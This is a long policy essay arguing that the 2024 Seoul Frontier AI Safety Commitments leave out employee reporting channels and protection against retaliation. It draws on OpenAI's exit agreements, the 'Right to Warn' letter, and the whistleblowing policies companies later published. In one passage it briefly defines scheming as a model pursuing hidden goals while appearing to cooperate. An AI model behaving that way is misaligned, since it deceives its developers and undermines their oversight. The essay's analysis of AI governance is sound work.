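# Whistleblowing and Internal Reporting Channels: What the Seoul AI Commitments Left Out

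## What the Seoul commitments say about accountability, and what they leave out

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, usually known as the Seoul commitments, are eight voluntary undertakings about how AI companies will handle severe risks from their most capable models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, with sixteen companies as signatories. The summit was the second in a series of international meetings on AI safety that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023.

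In the Seoul commitments, the companies promised "internal accountability", among other things. But the commitments give whistleblowers, insiders who report wrongdoing or danger at work, neither a route for reporting nor protection against punishment for doing so. Two weeks after the announcement, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies asked the industry for both in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). The European Union and California have since written their own rules on whistleblowing. People disagree about how much the gap in the Seoul text mattered.

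### Who signed, and what they signed

Nine of the original sixteen signatories are American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others are Cohere (Canada), Mistral AI (France), Naver and Samsung Electronics (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu.ai (China). Four more companies joined in February 2025, just before the next summit in Paris, bringing the total to twenty. The regulatory news service MLex (2025) named them as Nvidia, Magic AI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai. The update log on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page lists no changes since then, and the February entry concerns only the list of names, so the May 2024 wording still appears to stand.

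Each company's main commitment was to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* stated at the close of the Seoul meeting that developers that had not already done so would explain how they measure the risks of their models. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, a paper by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson from the UK's AI Security Institute, divides such a framework into risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. A reporting channel for employees would belong under governance.

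The eight commitments fall under three "outcomes". The table condenses their full text from the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

| Outcome | Commitment | What the companies undertake to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Managing risk | I | Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment |
| | II | Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and check whether a model has crossed them |
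| | III | Explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds |
| | IV | Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold; in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all |
| | V | Keep investing in their ability to do all this |
| 2. Accountability | VI | Adhere to I–V, with internal governance, assigned roles and resources |
| 3. Transparency | VII | Tell the public how they are implementing I–VI, with exceptions |
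| | VIII | Explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing the risks and the company's adherence |

In a preamble to the eight commitments, the companies also affirm a list of "current best practices", such as testing their models for dangerous weaknesses and investing in cybersecurity. Two of these practices are relevant to employees.

The proportions are telling. Five of the eight commitments deal with risk management, while accountability gets one commitment, a single sentence long.

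### The vocabulary of reporting

Understanding what the Seoul commitments leave out requires some terms from employment law and corporate compliance. A warehouse worker, for example, might notice that her employer keeps a fire exit chained shut.

An **internal reporting channel** is a set route for raising a concern inside the company, such as a hotline, a compliance officer or the board. The worker uses one if she calls the company's ethics line about the chain. **External reporting** means taking the concern to a regulator, another authority or an independent body outside the company. She does this if she writes to the fire inspectorate. **Public disclosure** means taking it to the press or the public, as she would by giving the local newspaper a photograph of the door.

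**Retaliation** is punishment for raising the concern. It can be dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit, the loss of company shares or a sudden transfer to permanent night shifts. A **non-disparagement agreement** is a contract term that forbids a person to criticise the company. If the worker leaves and her severance pay depends on such a term, she may hesitate to tell anyone about the fire exit.

A company can have some of these arrangements without the others. A hotline is of limited use to someone who expects to lose her job for calling it, and even if a rule protects her from dismissal, she still needs to know whom to call. We therefore need to check the Seoul text for both reporting channels and protection for the people who use them.

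### The passages nearest to employee reporting

Suppose an engineer at a signatory company sees test results that put a new model past the company's own risk threshold. She knows that no available safeguard would bring the risk back below it, and she learns that managers plan to release the model anyway. The release would break commitment IV. Whether the commitments cover employee reporting in practice depends on what the rest of the text provides for someone in her position.

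Commitment VI is where a reporting channel would most naturally fit. The companies undertake to keep the first five commitments, including by "developing and continuously reviewing internal accountability and governance frameworks" and by assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources. It does not specify who answers to whom. A company could appoint a chief risk officer with a budget, have a committee of executives review the framework every year, and fairly claim to have kept the commitment. If the engineer holds one of the assigned roles, raising the problem may be part of her job, but VI gives her little help if her superior is the one pressing for release. If she holds no such role, it gives her nothing to use. VI permits a hotline to the board, which would count as part of an internal accountability framework, but does not require one.

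Commitment I does give managers some information from staff, since risk assessments should consider the results of "internal and external evaluations" and employees run the internal ones. But managers commission those evaluations and decide what to do with the results. The engineer's concern is about that decision, and the commitments don't require anyone to hear it.

The noun "reporting" appears only once in the text, in the preamble's list of best practices, where the companies affirm that they will encourage "third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". Companies commonly do this with bug bounties, which pay outside researchers for finding flaws in a product. An employee is not a third party. A former employee arguably is, but this practice still doesn't suit the engineer's case well, because her problem is a decision she knows about only from working there, not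 a flaw that an outsider could find by probing the model.

The same list contains the only direct reference to insiders. The companies promise to invest in "insider threat safeguards" to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. "Insider threat" is a security term for a person who abuses legitimate access, such as an employee who steals files for a competitor. The promise is reasonable and narrow, covering weights but not documents such as a memo about a failed safety test. Still, the monitoring that catches a thief can also catch someone who copies a document for a regulator, and the text has no exception for a person who reports a danger in good faith.

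In Commitment VII, the companies promise to be open with the public about how they implement the first six commitments, unless openness would increase risk or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* noted this limit when it reported the signing. Where the exception applies, companies should still share more detail with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". A government could in principle learn of the engineer's test results this way, but it would learn of them from the company, and the managers whose decision worries her would be the ones weighing commercial harm against public benefit. Nothing in VII allows her to contact the government herself.

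Commitment VIII comes closest to an outside check on whether a company keeps its promises. Companies agree to explain how, "if at all", "governments, civil society, academics, and the public" take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the safety framework and the company's adherence to it. Because of the words "if at all", a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so. The commitment also doesn't create a body to which an engineer could report a concern.

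The commitments never use the words "employee", "staff", "worker", "whistleblower" or "retaliation". They refer to the people who work at the companies only implicitly, as holders of roles in Commitment VI and as a security risk in the preamble. They also don't mention non-disparagement agreements, so a signatory could enforce one against departing staff without breaking any of the eight commitments.

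Although the commitments do not mention internal reporting channels, some signatories had them. OpenAI described an anonymous "integrity hotline" to reporters in June 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. The companies also said that their approaches might evolve, and under commitment V they will take account of emerging best practice, although V covers the assessment and mitigation of risk, not the treatment of staff. The frameworks that followed kept some of this vagueness. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the companies' published policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It listed accountability as a shared element and described it as an intention to set up "internal and external oversight mechanisms", which could mean either a staff hotline or a committee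 that ordinary employees cannot reach.

### What early readers found missing

Few people have criticized the Seoul text on this point. It drew plenty of comment in its first weeks, much of it unfriendly, but the complaints were about other things.

Most critics objected that the pledges were voluntary. The Washington Times (2024) reported the day after the announcement that critics thought the pledges fell far short of what was needed. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt models that present extreme risks, and said regulation would have to follow. In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that companies hold all the leverage in a voluntary system because "they can simply decide to walk away". Adam Cantwell-Corn of the campaign group Connected by Data called the pledges a form of regulatory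 capture, meaning that the industry was in effect writing its own rules.

The omission appears to have gone unnoticed, even by a group with strong reason to look for gaps. ControlAI campaigns for binding limits on advanced AI. Its *Seoul's Global AI Summit* (2024), written two days after the signing, found "no particular measure sticking out for being missing or especially weak" in the commitments. It objected that governments could not enforce them.

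One technical AI safety commentary from May 2024 went through the commitments paragraph by paragraph and listed as regrettable omissions scheming (a model that pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate), alignment (making a model's goals match what its developers intend) and control (keeping a model safe even if its goals are bad). It also noted that the commitments did not cover internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company before any public release, but it did not include whistleblowing among the gaps. It tried to judge which companies were already complying with each paragraph, but called paragraph VI, the accountability commitment, "too meta to evaluate". An employee could hardly rely on that commitment if an informed outsider could not tell what compliance with it would look like.

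Cantwell-Corn wanted a say for the workers who will have to use AI systems and for those "on the sharp end" of them, and Davies regretted the weak representation of trade unions at the summit. Both were talking about people outside AI companies whose jobs AI affects. Their criticism did not cover employees who build an AI system and know something alarming about it.

Even the June letter does not criticize the Seoul text. Hilton and colleagues never mention the commitments, and the summit document they cite is the Bletchley Declaration of 2023. They do doubt that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" are enough to overcome the companies' financial incentives. That phrase fairly describes what commitment VI offers, but the letter does not make the connection. Computer Weekly came close to making it that month, when it discussed the letter alongside the pledges and presented the signers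 as people who thought voluntary arrangements inadequate. Bengio links the two documents, having praised the commitments in May and endorsed the letter in June.

Later assessments mostly focused on whether the companies had delivered their frameworks. In February 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the original sixteen companies, giving none higher than a B-minus and six an F. Its announcement, in Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), criticised vague risk thresholds and unpublished policies but did not mention the treatment of staff. Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, a commentary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, read the accountability outcome as requiring companies to keep their policies up to date. By July 2026 the concern had shifted to companies retreating from their promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat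 from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, had found the largest developers had weakened key safety commitments.

The Seoul text contains no explicit protection for people who report violations of safety commitments. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies' own policies for such protection. One of its many items covers people who report violations of safety frameworks and of public AI safety commitments, a category broad enough to include the Seoul ones. Three of the eight companies earned points on that item, and the other five scored zero.

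## The case that the omission was serious

When OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments on 21 May 2024, it was in the middle of a scandal over how it treated departing staff. Most of the argument that the commitments should have covered employee reporting comes from that scandal and from an open letter published two weeks after the signing.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

On 17 May, four days before the Seoul announcement, the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed the terms of the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the ownership stake they had already earned. At a startup, that stake can be worth far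 more than an employee's salary. Confidentiality agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but companies rarely enforce them by threatening to take away pay that people have already earned.

A second Vox story, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. A separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their equity. In two cases the papers expired after only seven days, and OpenAI resisted requests for more time to find a lawyer. One former employee declined to sign and took legal advice. OpenAI then changed its approach and told him he could not take part in tender offers unless he signed, so he might never have been able to sell the equity he kept. Tender offers are occasional sales at which staff of a private company can sell their shares.

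Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, refused to sign when he quit in April 2024. He told the New York Times, in a story reprinted by the NZ Herald, that he had been ready to forfeit all his vested equity, which was worth about $1.7 million and made up most of what he owned. He said in a statement, reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, that he and his wife had decided his freedom to speak up later mattered more than the money. But he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining, so he could call OpenAI reckless in public but could not publish an internal test result to prove it.

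Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had caught it about a month earlier. The leaked documents made these accounts harder to accept. Kwon had signed the separation letter with the 60-day deadline, and in April 2023 Altman had signed incorporation papers that gave the company wide power to cancel equity, though neither signature proves that the signer had read every clause. Fortune (2025) reported a court declaration in which Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who was by then at the rival company Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew.

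OpenAI reversed its policy on 23 May. In a memo described by NBC Los Angeles, it told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement, and would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. It also promised to drop those terms from its standard exit papers. The company made an exception for mutual agreements, in which it had also promised not to disparage the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) accordingly described those released as "a majority of past employees".

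The Seoul announcement thus came between the apology and the memo. When OpenAI promised "internal accountability", it had not yet released the former staff who had signed its lifelong agreements. Kokotajlo complained that the company "only course-corrected under public pressure". The timing shows that a company could keep all eight commitments while making people choose between their savings and their right to criticise it. It doesn't show that the drafters knowingly ignored the problem, since they had probably settled most of the wording before 17 May.

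### The letter and its four principles

Thirteen people published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June, twelve days after OpenAI's memo. By TIME's count, eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Kokotajlo said the current employees feared retaliation.

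Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only person who signed the letter by name while still working at an AI company. He wrote that he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers and no specific criticism of how they treated whistleblowers. He signed partly to make clear that the demands were not just about OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, represented the group without charge.

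The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. **No gagging over risk.** A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk-related concerns, and will not punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". The word "hindering" seems broad enough to cover exclusion from tender offers as well as outright cancellation. A company could still forbid criticism on other subjects, such as pay.
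2. **An anonymous route.** Current and former employees can take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The process has to be "verifiably" anonymous, which suggests that a company's word alone would not be enough. This principle combines an internal reporting channel with external reporting.
3. **A culture of open criticism.** Employees may raise risk-related concerns openly with the same three bodies and with the public, provided that they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
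4. **No retaliation for disclosure as a last resort.** A company will not punish people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The letter cites the Bletchley Declaration but never mentions Seoul, so its relevance to the Seoul commitments is an inference, though not a difficult one.

### The argument, step by step

The letter's premise is that companies know things outsiders do not about what their systems can do, how well the safeguards work, and how large the different risks are. OpenAI launched its GPT-4o model on 13 May, eight days before the Seoul announcement. In July the Washington Post reported that the company had "squeezed" safety testing into a week, and Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024) repeated the claim. OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners" but conceded that the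 launch had been stressful for its teams. People outside the company could begin to judge which account was fairer only after insiders talked.

According to the signatories, companies have only weak obligations to share this knowledge with governments, no obligation to share it with civil society, and strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. The signatories therefore do not think that all companies will share it voluntarily.

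If governments cannot see inside the companies, current and former employees are "among the few people" who can hold those companies to account. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) list other sources of information, such as third-party audits and safety evaluations before release, but note that the United States had mostly not made them mandatory. They also think that insiders would remain useful under much stronger regulation. Securities trading is already heavily regulated, yet the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. Better government oversight would make the argument for insiders less urgent, but the argument would still hold.

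The next step in the argument is that employees have reasons to keep quiet. Confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except "the very companies that may be failing to address these issues", and some fear retaliation. The best evidence for this step is OpenAI's exit papers. Leopold Aschenbrenner's account also supports it. He worked on the company's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. He said in a podcast interview that he wrote a memo about weak security, shared it with the board after a serious incident, and then received an official warning from human resources. OpenAI later fired him, citing a leak of information, but he said the company told him the memo was why he was fired and not just warned. This is only his side, and thezvi, who summarised the interview, had seen no response from OpenAI more than a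 week later.

Ordinary whistleblower protections mostly cover reports of illegal acts, and no law yet deals with many of the risks that worry the signatories. If an engineer learns that her company will release a model past its own risk threshold, the release would break Seoul commitment IV, but that commitment is voluntary. Unless the company has also broken a law, for example by deceiving investors, her report may describe nothing illegal, and those protections may not cover her if the company retaliates.

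### What this means for commitment VI

Under commitment VI, a company designs its own accountability framework, assigns the roles and decides whether they work. A watchdog or government can read the published description, but employees are usually the ones who find out whether the company follows it.

Kokotajlo gave an example of how a safety process might fail in practice. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint "deployment safety board", which was supposed to review new models for major risks before release. He said he had been told that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4. When the board learned of the tests, he said, it did nothing to stop a wider rollout. Microsoft denied this when the story ran, saying that the tests had used no OpenAI models. A board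 of this kind would easily fit under commitment VI. If Kokotajlo was right, the board would have satisfied the commitment's wording while failing to do its job, and outsiders would have had little chance of noticing.

OpenAI also had a more ambitious structure, a nonprofit board with power over the whole company. That board fired Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days, and most of the board's members resigned. The signatories may well have had this episode in mind when they wrote that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" were not enough. The episode doesn't show that internal governance never works, but a board cannot act on concerns it hasn't heard, and the Seoul text doesn't guarantee employees a way to report them to the board.

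If the Seoul text had included the letter's ban on gagging, OpenAI's exit agreements would have breached its pledge from the day it signed. The commitments would still have been voluntary, but journalists and former employees could have compared the agreements with a specific promise.

### Where the argument is open to attack

The letter makes no specific allegation about any model or decision, so Platformer's headline question, *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, was fair. The signatories can answer that confidentiality agreements prevented them from giving details. That may be true, but readers could not tell which signatories had something to reveal, and Nanda had said that he did not. The letter works better as an argument about incentives than as evidence that companies were hiding a particular danger.

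The letter's evidence also relies heavily on one company. The signatories mention a "history of such cases" across the industry but describe none. The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024) offers some support from elsewhere. It quoted Chris Baker, a lawyer who had won a $27 million settlement for Google employees over claims that the company used confidentiality agreements to block whistleblowing. Google also signed the Seoul commitments, but neither case is much evidence about the other fourteen companies that originally signed them. Nanda, who signed the letter while at Google DeepMind, still works there and leads a research team, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. This is mildly reassuring, but he had no complaint against his employer, so his case is a poor test of whether it retaliates.

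The signatories doubt that companies will share information voluntarily, yet they ask the same companies for voluntary promises. They knew that this was not enough. Kokotajlo's group also called on lawmakers to regulate the industry, and Saunders (2024), another signatory, told the US Senate that September that an independent oversight organisation and mandatory transparency would be important steps. Still, some of the promises would be easy to check. For example, a departing employee can see whether her exit papers contain a non-disparagement clause. Retaliation is much harder to prove, because a company can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal.

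The most contested demand was the principle on publishing confidential information. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the letter a serious error, in a reply that thezvi quoted. He accepted that most professions that manage risk end up with some whistleblower protection. But he argued that confidential information from a leading AI company can be "outright dangerous" if made public, and that the signatories were asking for "carte blanche to make disclosures at will". He would have preferred a narrower right to discuss risks without confidential material. He also worried about trust inside the companies, where he said leaders had let staff talk openly about catastrophe for years on the understanding that nobody would leak.

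The signatories accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information "unnecessarily", and that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. Until then, they wrote, employees should remain free to go to the public. These limits only partly answer Achiam's objection. The letter does not define an adequate process or specify who decides that one has failed, which in practice leaves the judgement to the employee. The principle also does not repeat the exception for trade secrets that the signatories attached to open criticism. Someone who published a full evaluation to prove that a model could plan cyberattacks might also give attackers useful instructions.

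On the other side, confidential information is often the only proof. If the engineer can say she is worried but cannot mention the test results, her managers can say she is mistaken. Perhaps no rule handles both cases well. thezvi, who was otherwise sympathetic to the letter, thought the other three principles should be uncontroversial but that this one was "asking a lot". Bullock and Arnold, who want legal protection for AI whistleblowers, warn that an overly broad law could let disgruntled employees pass technical secrets to competitors. They praise a federal bill that covers reports to the government or inside the company but not disclosures to the media.

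This objection weakens the case about Seoul less than it weakens the letter itself, because the companies could have promised a protected channel for reporting to the board and an end to non-disparagement agreements over safety without allowing anyone to publish secrets. Achiam himself thought the spirit of the letter was sensible.

### Replies from the companies and complaints to the authorities

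OpenAI responded the same day that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It pointed to its anonymous integrity hotline and, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*, to a new Safety and Security Committee led by board members and the company's safety leaders. Its statement did not address the four principles. The hotline partly provided the anonymous route that the signatories wanted, but they had also asked for access to regulators and an independent body, and for anonymity that staff could verify. Google declined to comment to the New York Times.

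Jacob Hilton, one of the signatories, gave OpenAI credit for dropping the non-disparagement terms. But he said in The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI* that employees might still fear being fired and sued for damages. Bullock and Arnold note that OpenAI's promise did not change the law that had let it propose such terms, so any other AI company could still write similar ones.

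That same June, OpenAI whistleblowers filed a formal complaint with the SEC, the US securities regulator, and on 1 July their lawyers wrote to its chair. According to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*, the lawyers' letter described their clients as "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers, so it is unclear how many there were or whether any had signed the June letter. The whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive the rewards that federal law offers whistleblowers. They also objected that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures.

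The complaint relied on an SEC rule that forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation. The rule gave the whistleblowers a legal basis for objecting to OpenAI's contracts, but it would not have given them one for objecting to the release of a dangerous model unless the release might also have violated securities law.

Members of Congress took up the issue in July and August. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator from Iowa who had long campaigned against restrictive agreements, cited both the complaint and the open letter when he asked Altman for the revised contracts and for how often employees had sought the company's permission to give information to federal authorities. OpenAI said that it had voided the non-disparagement terms in May and updated its documents, but Press Herald reported on 2 August that the company had not yet given Grassley's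 staff the records they had requested in July. Warren and Trahan (2024), two Democratic members of Congress, raised the exit agreements and the open letter in a letter to Altman a week later. A separate group of five senators had asked OpenAI to give up its power to exclude people from tender offers. The company repeated in its answer that it would not cancel vested equity, which is a separate matter from access to tender offers.

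The whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said in July 2024 that the SEC had responded to the complaint. It was unclear then whether the agency had opened an investigation, and no outcome appears to have become public since. The SEC still enforces the rule. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026) describes a fine against the retailer Foot Locker for separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from whistleblowing.

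## The case for leaving reporting channels to the companies

Nobody appears to have defended the Seoul omission in public, perhaps because few people noticed it. But in other settings, companies, lawyers and commentators have made many of the points a defender could use.

### What a defender could say

A defender would probably start by arguing that the companies could hardly have settled the details of reporting channels in a short statement of principle, because the sixteen original signatories came from six countries, each with its own employment law. No signatory seems to have made this argument, but OpenAI's whistleblowing policy supports it. The policy, adopted in January 2026, runs to 13 pages and ends with an appendix of terms for particular countries (OpenAI, 2026). In India, a report of sexual harassment goes to a special committee under a 2013 law. In Ireland, staff may also turn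 to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner. In the European Union, the law may protect someone who goes to the press, but only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

However, they didn't need to. The appendix adjusts the details but keeps the main promise that OpenAI "strictly prohibits Retaliation against anyone who raises concerns in good faith". The Seoul text had room for a one-sentence promise like this.

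A stronger argument is that Commitment VI left each company to design its own accountability framework, so a company could fit a reporting channel to the safety framework it had just promised to write. Two companies have publicly done this. OpenAI's first example of an "AI Safety Concern" is noncompliance with its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has a policy for reporting breaches of its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). An engineer at either company who knows it is about to release a model past its risk threshold can now report this through a channel that no international text required.

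Some companies had channels before they signed. OpenAI opened its Integrity Line, the hotline it pointed to when the right-to-warn letter came out, in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). Staff can use it anonymously if they would rather not go to their manager, human resources, Compliance or Legal. The big listed American signatories also had hotlines, at least for accounting complaints, because US law requires listed companies' audit committees to take those complaints from employees anonymously. A defender of leaving channels to the companies could conclude that a promise to set them up would have added little.

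OpenAI's case is awkward for this argument. Daniel Kokotajlo resigned the same month the Integrity Line hotline opened, but it did not help him because his problem was the exit agreement.

Companies do defend confidentiality openly. OpenAI distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which it forbids current and former staff to do unless the law protects the disclosure. It cites the technology's implications for US national security. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* accepts that executives "rightly fear" giving staff free rein to release trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Like Joshua Achiam's objection to the letter, this is a reason to limit public disclosure, not to leave out an internal channel. The article, by a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers, reports that almost all of them tried an official channel before they approached the media,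 so a company that worries about leaks should want its channel to work.

Existing law also provides some protection. The Institute for Law & AI has pointed out that California's Labor Code already protects private employees who report a violation of any federal, state or local law, either to a government agency or inside the company. The code also forbids employers to adopt policies that prevent whistleblowing. Many of the American signatories' AI staff work in California, so they already had this protection when their companies made the Seoul commitments. It does little for an engineer who reports that a company broke one of those commitments without breaking the law.

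A more cynical defence is that a clause on whistleblowing would have changed nothing. Juliette Powell, a New York University professor who has studied employee protests, told TechRepublic in June 2024 that big technology companies were very unlikely to agree to the letter's terms and enforce them. If she was right, the clause would have been another promise the companies broke. But Powell was criticising the companies, and her point is stronger as a criticism of them than as a defence of leaving the clause out.

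### Other pledges, before and after Seoul

The omission also looks less odd beside the voluntary commitments that seven American companies, all later Seoul signatories, made at the White House in July 2023. The companies promised to invest in "insider threat safeguards" and to encourage outsiders to report flaws in their systems, but said nothing about employees who report dangers. The Seoul preamble repeats both promises almost word for word, so its drafters may simply have carried over the omission.

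The G7 countries published their *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* that October. It encourages companies to let users and third parties report vulnerabilities, through mechanisms open to "a diverse set of stakeholders". An employee might count as a stakeholder, but the code has no provision on retaliation. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, published the same month, is guidance, not a pledge. Its section on reporting vulnerabilities is mainly about outsiders.

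The Seoul text was normal by the standards of 2023. That helps explain the omission but does less to excuse it, because Vox had already published OpenAI's exit terms when the companies signed.

The gap seems to have survived into the most prominent pledge since. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, all Seoul signatories, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary document of two pages, one of which is for signatures. It sets out four layers of control:

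1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board, which receives reports from the teams running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

Mascellino's account of the accord mentions neither a general reporting channel for employees nor a ban on retaliation. Still, the accord is more specific than commitment VI. An engineer on a team that runs the controls would have a route to the board, at least through her team's reports, but a colleague in another department would not.

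Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Londono (2026) was warmer in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute. He called the voluntary framework "in many ways a positive step" and saw it as a path towards self-regulation, though with questions still open. No named commentator comes much closer to defending Seoul's general approach.

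The companies could still fill the gap. Mascellino reports that they also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety. Those standards could include a reporting channel without any change to the accord, since accountants commonly treat a staff hotline as an internal control.

### What the companies have published

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has campaigned since July 2025 for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. When the campaign began, Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), the German organisation that hosts AIWI, said that OpenAI was the only frontier company that had published its policy. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025.

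| | OpenAI (January 2026 version) | Anthropic (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services | Employees and board members; apparently also research partners |
| About what | Misconduct and AI safety concerns | Suspected noncompliance with the RSP |
| To whom | The Compliance team; for misconduct also managers, human resources, Legal and others | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the company's president if the report is about that officer |
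| Anonymously? | Yes, through the Integrity Line | Yes, through the outside reporting tool NAVEX |
| Policy public? | Yes, since October 2024 | In part |

OpenAI handles its two kinds of report differently. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days, investigates it, and normally updates the reporter within 30 days. In some cases, including complaints of retaliation, it may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation to ask whether they have suffered for speaking up.

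When someone raises an AI safety concern, Compliance consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can escalate the matter to senior leadership, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also conclude that the company is making a business or policy decision with the appropriate people involved, and take no further action. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. If the engineer's managers have read her test results and still want to release the model, the review might only confirm that the right people made the decision. She might do better to report an intentional violation of the company's safety policies, which counts as misconduct and would normally lead to an investigation.

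OpenAI's staff are also "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", such as a regulator, Congress or the California attorney general, without telling the company first. The policy lists only public bodies as outside authorities, not journalists or independent evaluators, and it gives media leaks as an example of misconduct. It appears to cover former employees, whom the exit agreements silenced, only in the EU, where the law requires it.

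AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rated OpenAI's policy as the most comprehensive that any frontier AI company had published. AIWI judged that the new version at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations on the earlier one, including three of the five it considered critical. It still found no way to appeal the outcome of a report, and no commitment to report on how well the system works. It was also unclear how independent the Compliance team is of Legal, human resources and senior executives.

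None of this looks unprompted. OpenAI (2024) published its first policy, which was three pages long, five months after the scandal over exit agreements. The longer version is dated 12 January 2026, less than two weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, and mentions that law by name. However, OpenAI told AIWI that it had started the revision before seeing AIWI's criticisms.

Anthropic has a better claim to have acted voluntarily. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits it as the first AI company to publish such a policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. This seems a little generous, because AIWI's own campaign had more than 35 signatories by then and California had already passed SB 53. The Future of Life Institute had also been asking about the policy for its AI Safety Index, which grades companies on safety. Its *Indicator Whistleblowing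 Policy Transparency* (2025), part of the index's Winter 2025 edition, recorded that Anthropic had no public policy but planned to share more soon.

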